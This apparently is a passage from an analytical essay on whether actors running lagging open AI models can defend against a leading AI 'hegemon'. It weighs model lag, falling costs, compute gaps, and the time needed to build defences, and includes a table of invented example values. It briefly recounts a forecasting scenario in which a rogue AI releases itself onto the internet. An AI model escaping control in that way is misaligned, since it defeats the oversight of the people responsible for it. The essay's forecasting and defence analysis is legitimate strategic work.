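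Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* discusses two limits that could slow the scenario down: the computing power needed to improve AI, and the time needed to build factories and satisfy regulators. On the first, the AI 2027 team responds that smarter researchers use computers more efficiently, and attributes about half of AI's growth since 2020 to better methods. Better methods do not speed up construction, though. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise expects physical research and development to have advanced less by 2030 than anything digital.

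That supports Davidson's argument about attacks that need new factories, but not about hacking or persuasion, which use computers and phones that already exist. It also slows the defender, whose AI may design a better air filter in an afternoon, though making and installing enough of them could take two years.

### How far behind holders are

Open-weight models lagged by seven months on AISI's simulated attack on a small company, but the lag could be different for harder tasks. Households are probably further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less on several general measures.

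Both figures compare models that outsiders can test. A hegemon inside a leading company could use the company's newest model for months before anyone else saw it, adding those months to the holder's lag.

Falling prices also help holders catch up. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If that continued, then after about 11 months a holder with a tenth of the hegemon's budget could buy as much AI work at today's level of capability as the hegemon can buy now.

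The estimate depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. The same holder would need about nine months at the first rate and about two years at the second. The hegemon would also pay the lower prices, and could spend the savings on more copies or a newer model.

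Cheaper AI is therefore most useful for defensive tasks that can be completed. A holder can eventually afford to check all its software for a known kind of flaw, and at that point how much AI the hegemon can afford no longer matters for that flaw. In a continuing contest to outthink the hegemon, falling prices may leave the holder as far behind as before.

Even a large country can be short of computing power. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Ben Cottier estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, China, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two data centers doesn't show how much computing power each country has in total, but the gap suggests how hard it would be for most states to catch up by building their own data centers.

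Copying the leader's model would not close that gap. In the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, one of the rogue AIs releases itself onto the internet, and more than a dozen governments start using it. They have one of the most capable AIs in the world for almost nothing, yet they still expect to fall behind the United States because it has far more computers to run and improve its own AI.

### Whether the gap is growing

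A lag of seven months matters more when AI improves faster. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%.

The outlook changed in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, largely because AI was helping with the research. They calculated that this speedup was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

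If only the leader speeds up, the lag grows. Suppose a holder's supplier is seven months behind and keeps improving at the old rate while the leader moves twice as fast. After a year, the supplier would need another 19 months to reach the level the leader had by then. Open-model developers can also use AI to speed up their research, so the lag may grow more slowly or not at all. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible for Anthropic, so the lag could also be much shorter or longer than 19 months.

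Theft could shrink the gap. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training such an AI, and maybe the model itself. A state with good spies might then catch up in weeks, while a hospital or a small business would have to wait for someone to release a comparable model.

### Catching up and installing defenses

Davidson compares the hegemon's construction time with the defender's lag, but the defender also needs time to build. Suppose the hegemon discovers a new form of attack today and needs some months to prepare it. The defender must wait for its AI to catch up far enough to design a defense, and then needs more months to install it. The defender is exposed if these two delays together are longer than the hegemon's preparation.

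The table uses a seven-month lag and invented values for the other times. It assumes that the holder can't start until its AI has caught up.

| Attack | Hegemon's preparation | Holder's installation | Time the holder is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New way to break into software, quick installer | 1 month | 2 weeks | 6.5 months |
| New way to break into software, slow installer | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months |
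| Robot army, defenses faster to build than the army | 36 months | 24 months | None, with 5 months to spare |
| Robot army, defenses as slow to build as the army | 36 months | 36 months | 7 months |

Against software attacks, nearly all the danger comes from the holder's lag behind the strongest AI, so even a very efficient holder is exposed for half a year. Kokotajlo's worry fits this case well. Against a robot army, the outcome depends more on construction times. If attack and defense take equally long to build, the holder is exposed for exactly as long as its lag, no matter how slow construction is.

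Slow construction still helps the holder in that last case. When the army is ready after 36 months, the holder has been building for 29 and could have about 80% of its defenses in place. If both sides could build everything in eight months, the holder would have finished only one month's work, or about 12%, when the army was ready. Davidson's argument is therefore fairly strong when most of a defense is nearly as good as all of it, which may be true of interceptors on a border but perhaps not of security fixes in a network.

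There is some evidence on how long installation takes. Ukraine was shooting down most of Russia's jet-powered drones by late November, about five months after Russia began launching them in large numbers. Ukraine had a great deal of foreign help and every reason to hurry. In the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, superhuman AIs estimate that the world would need nearly a year to make enough special chips to enforce a treaty. The group expects very fast progress, so it is notable that its forecast allows this much time for hardware.

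A holder can avoid much of this delay by starting early. Air filters, manual controls and provably secure software work against attacks that nobody has invented yet, so the holder can install them before its AI catches up. If a network needs two years of work and the holder starts a year before the hegemon makes its discovery, half the work is done by then. This is the best part of Buterin's program for a holder acting alone. But the holder must spend the money before seeing the threat, and must guess which general defenses a much better AI won't be able to get around.

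If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, many holders don't have two years. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan, published in July, to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. A six-month lag would then be a twentieth of the transition rather than half, and holders could install slower defenses between advances. But the plan calls for a deal among all the major powers and a slowdown that the United States and China could verify, so no holder could get the extra time alone.
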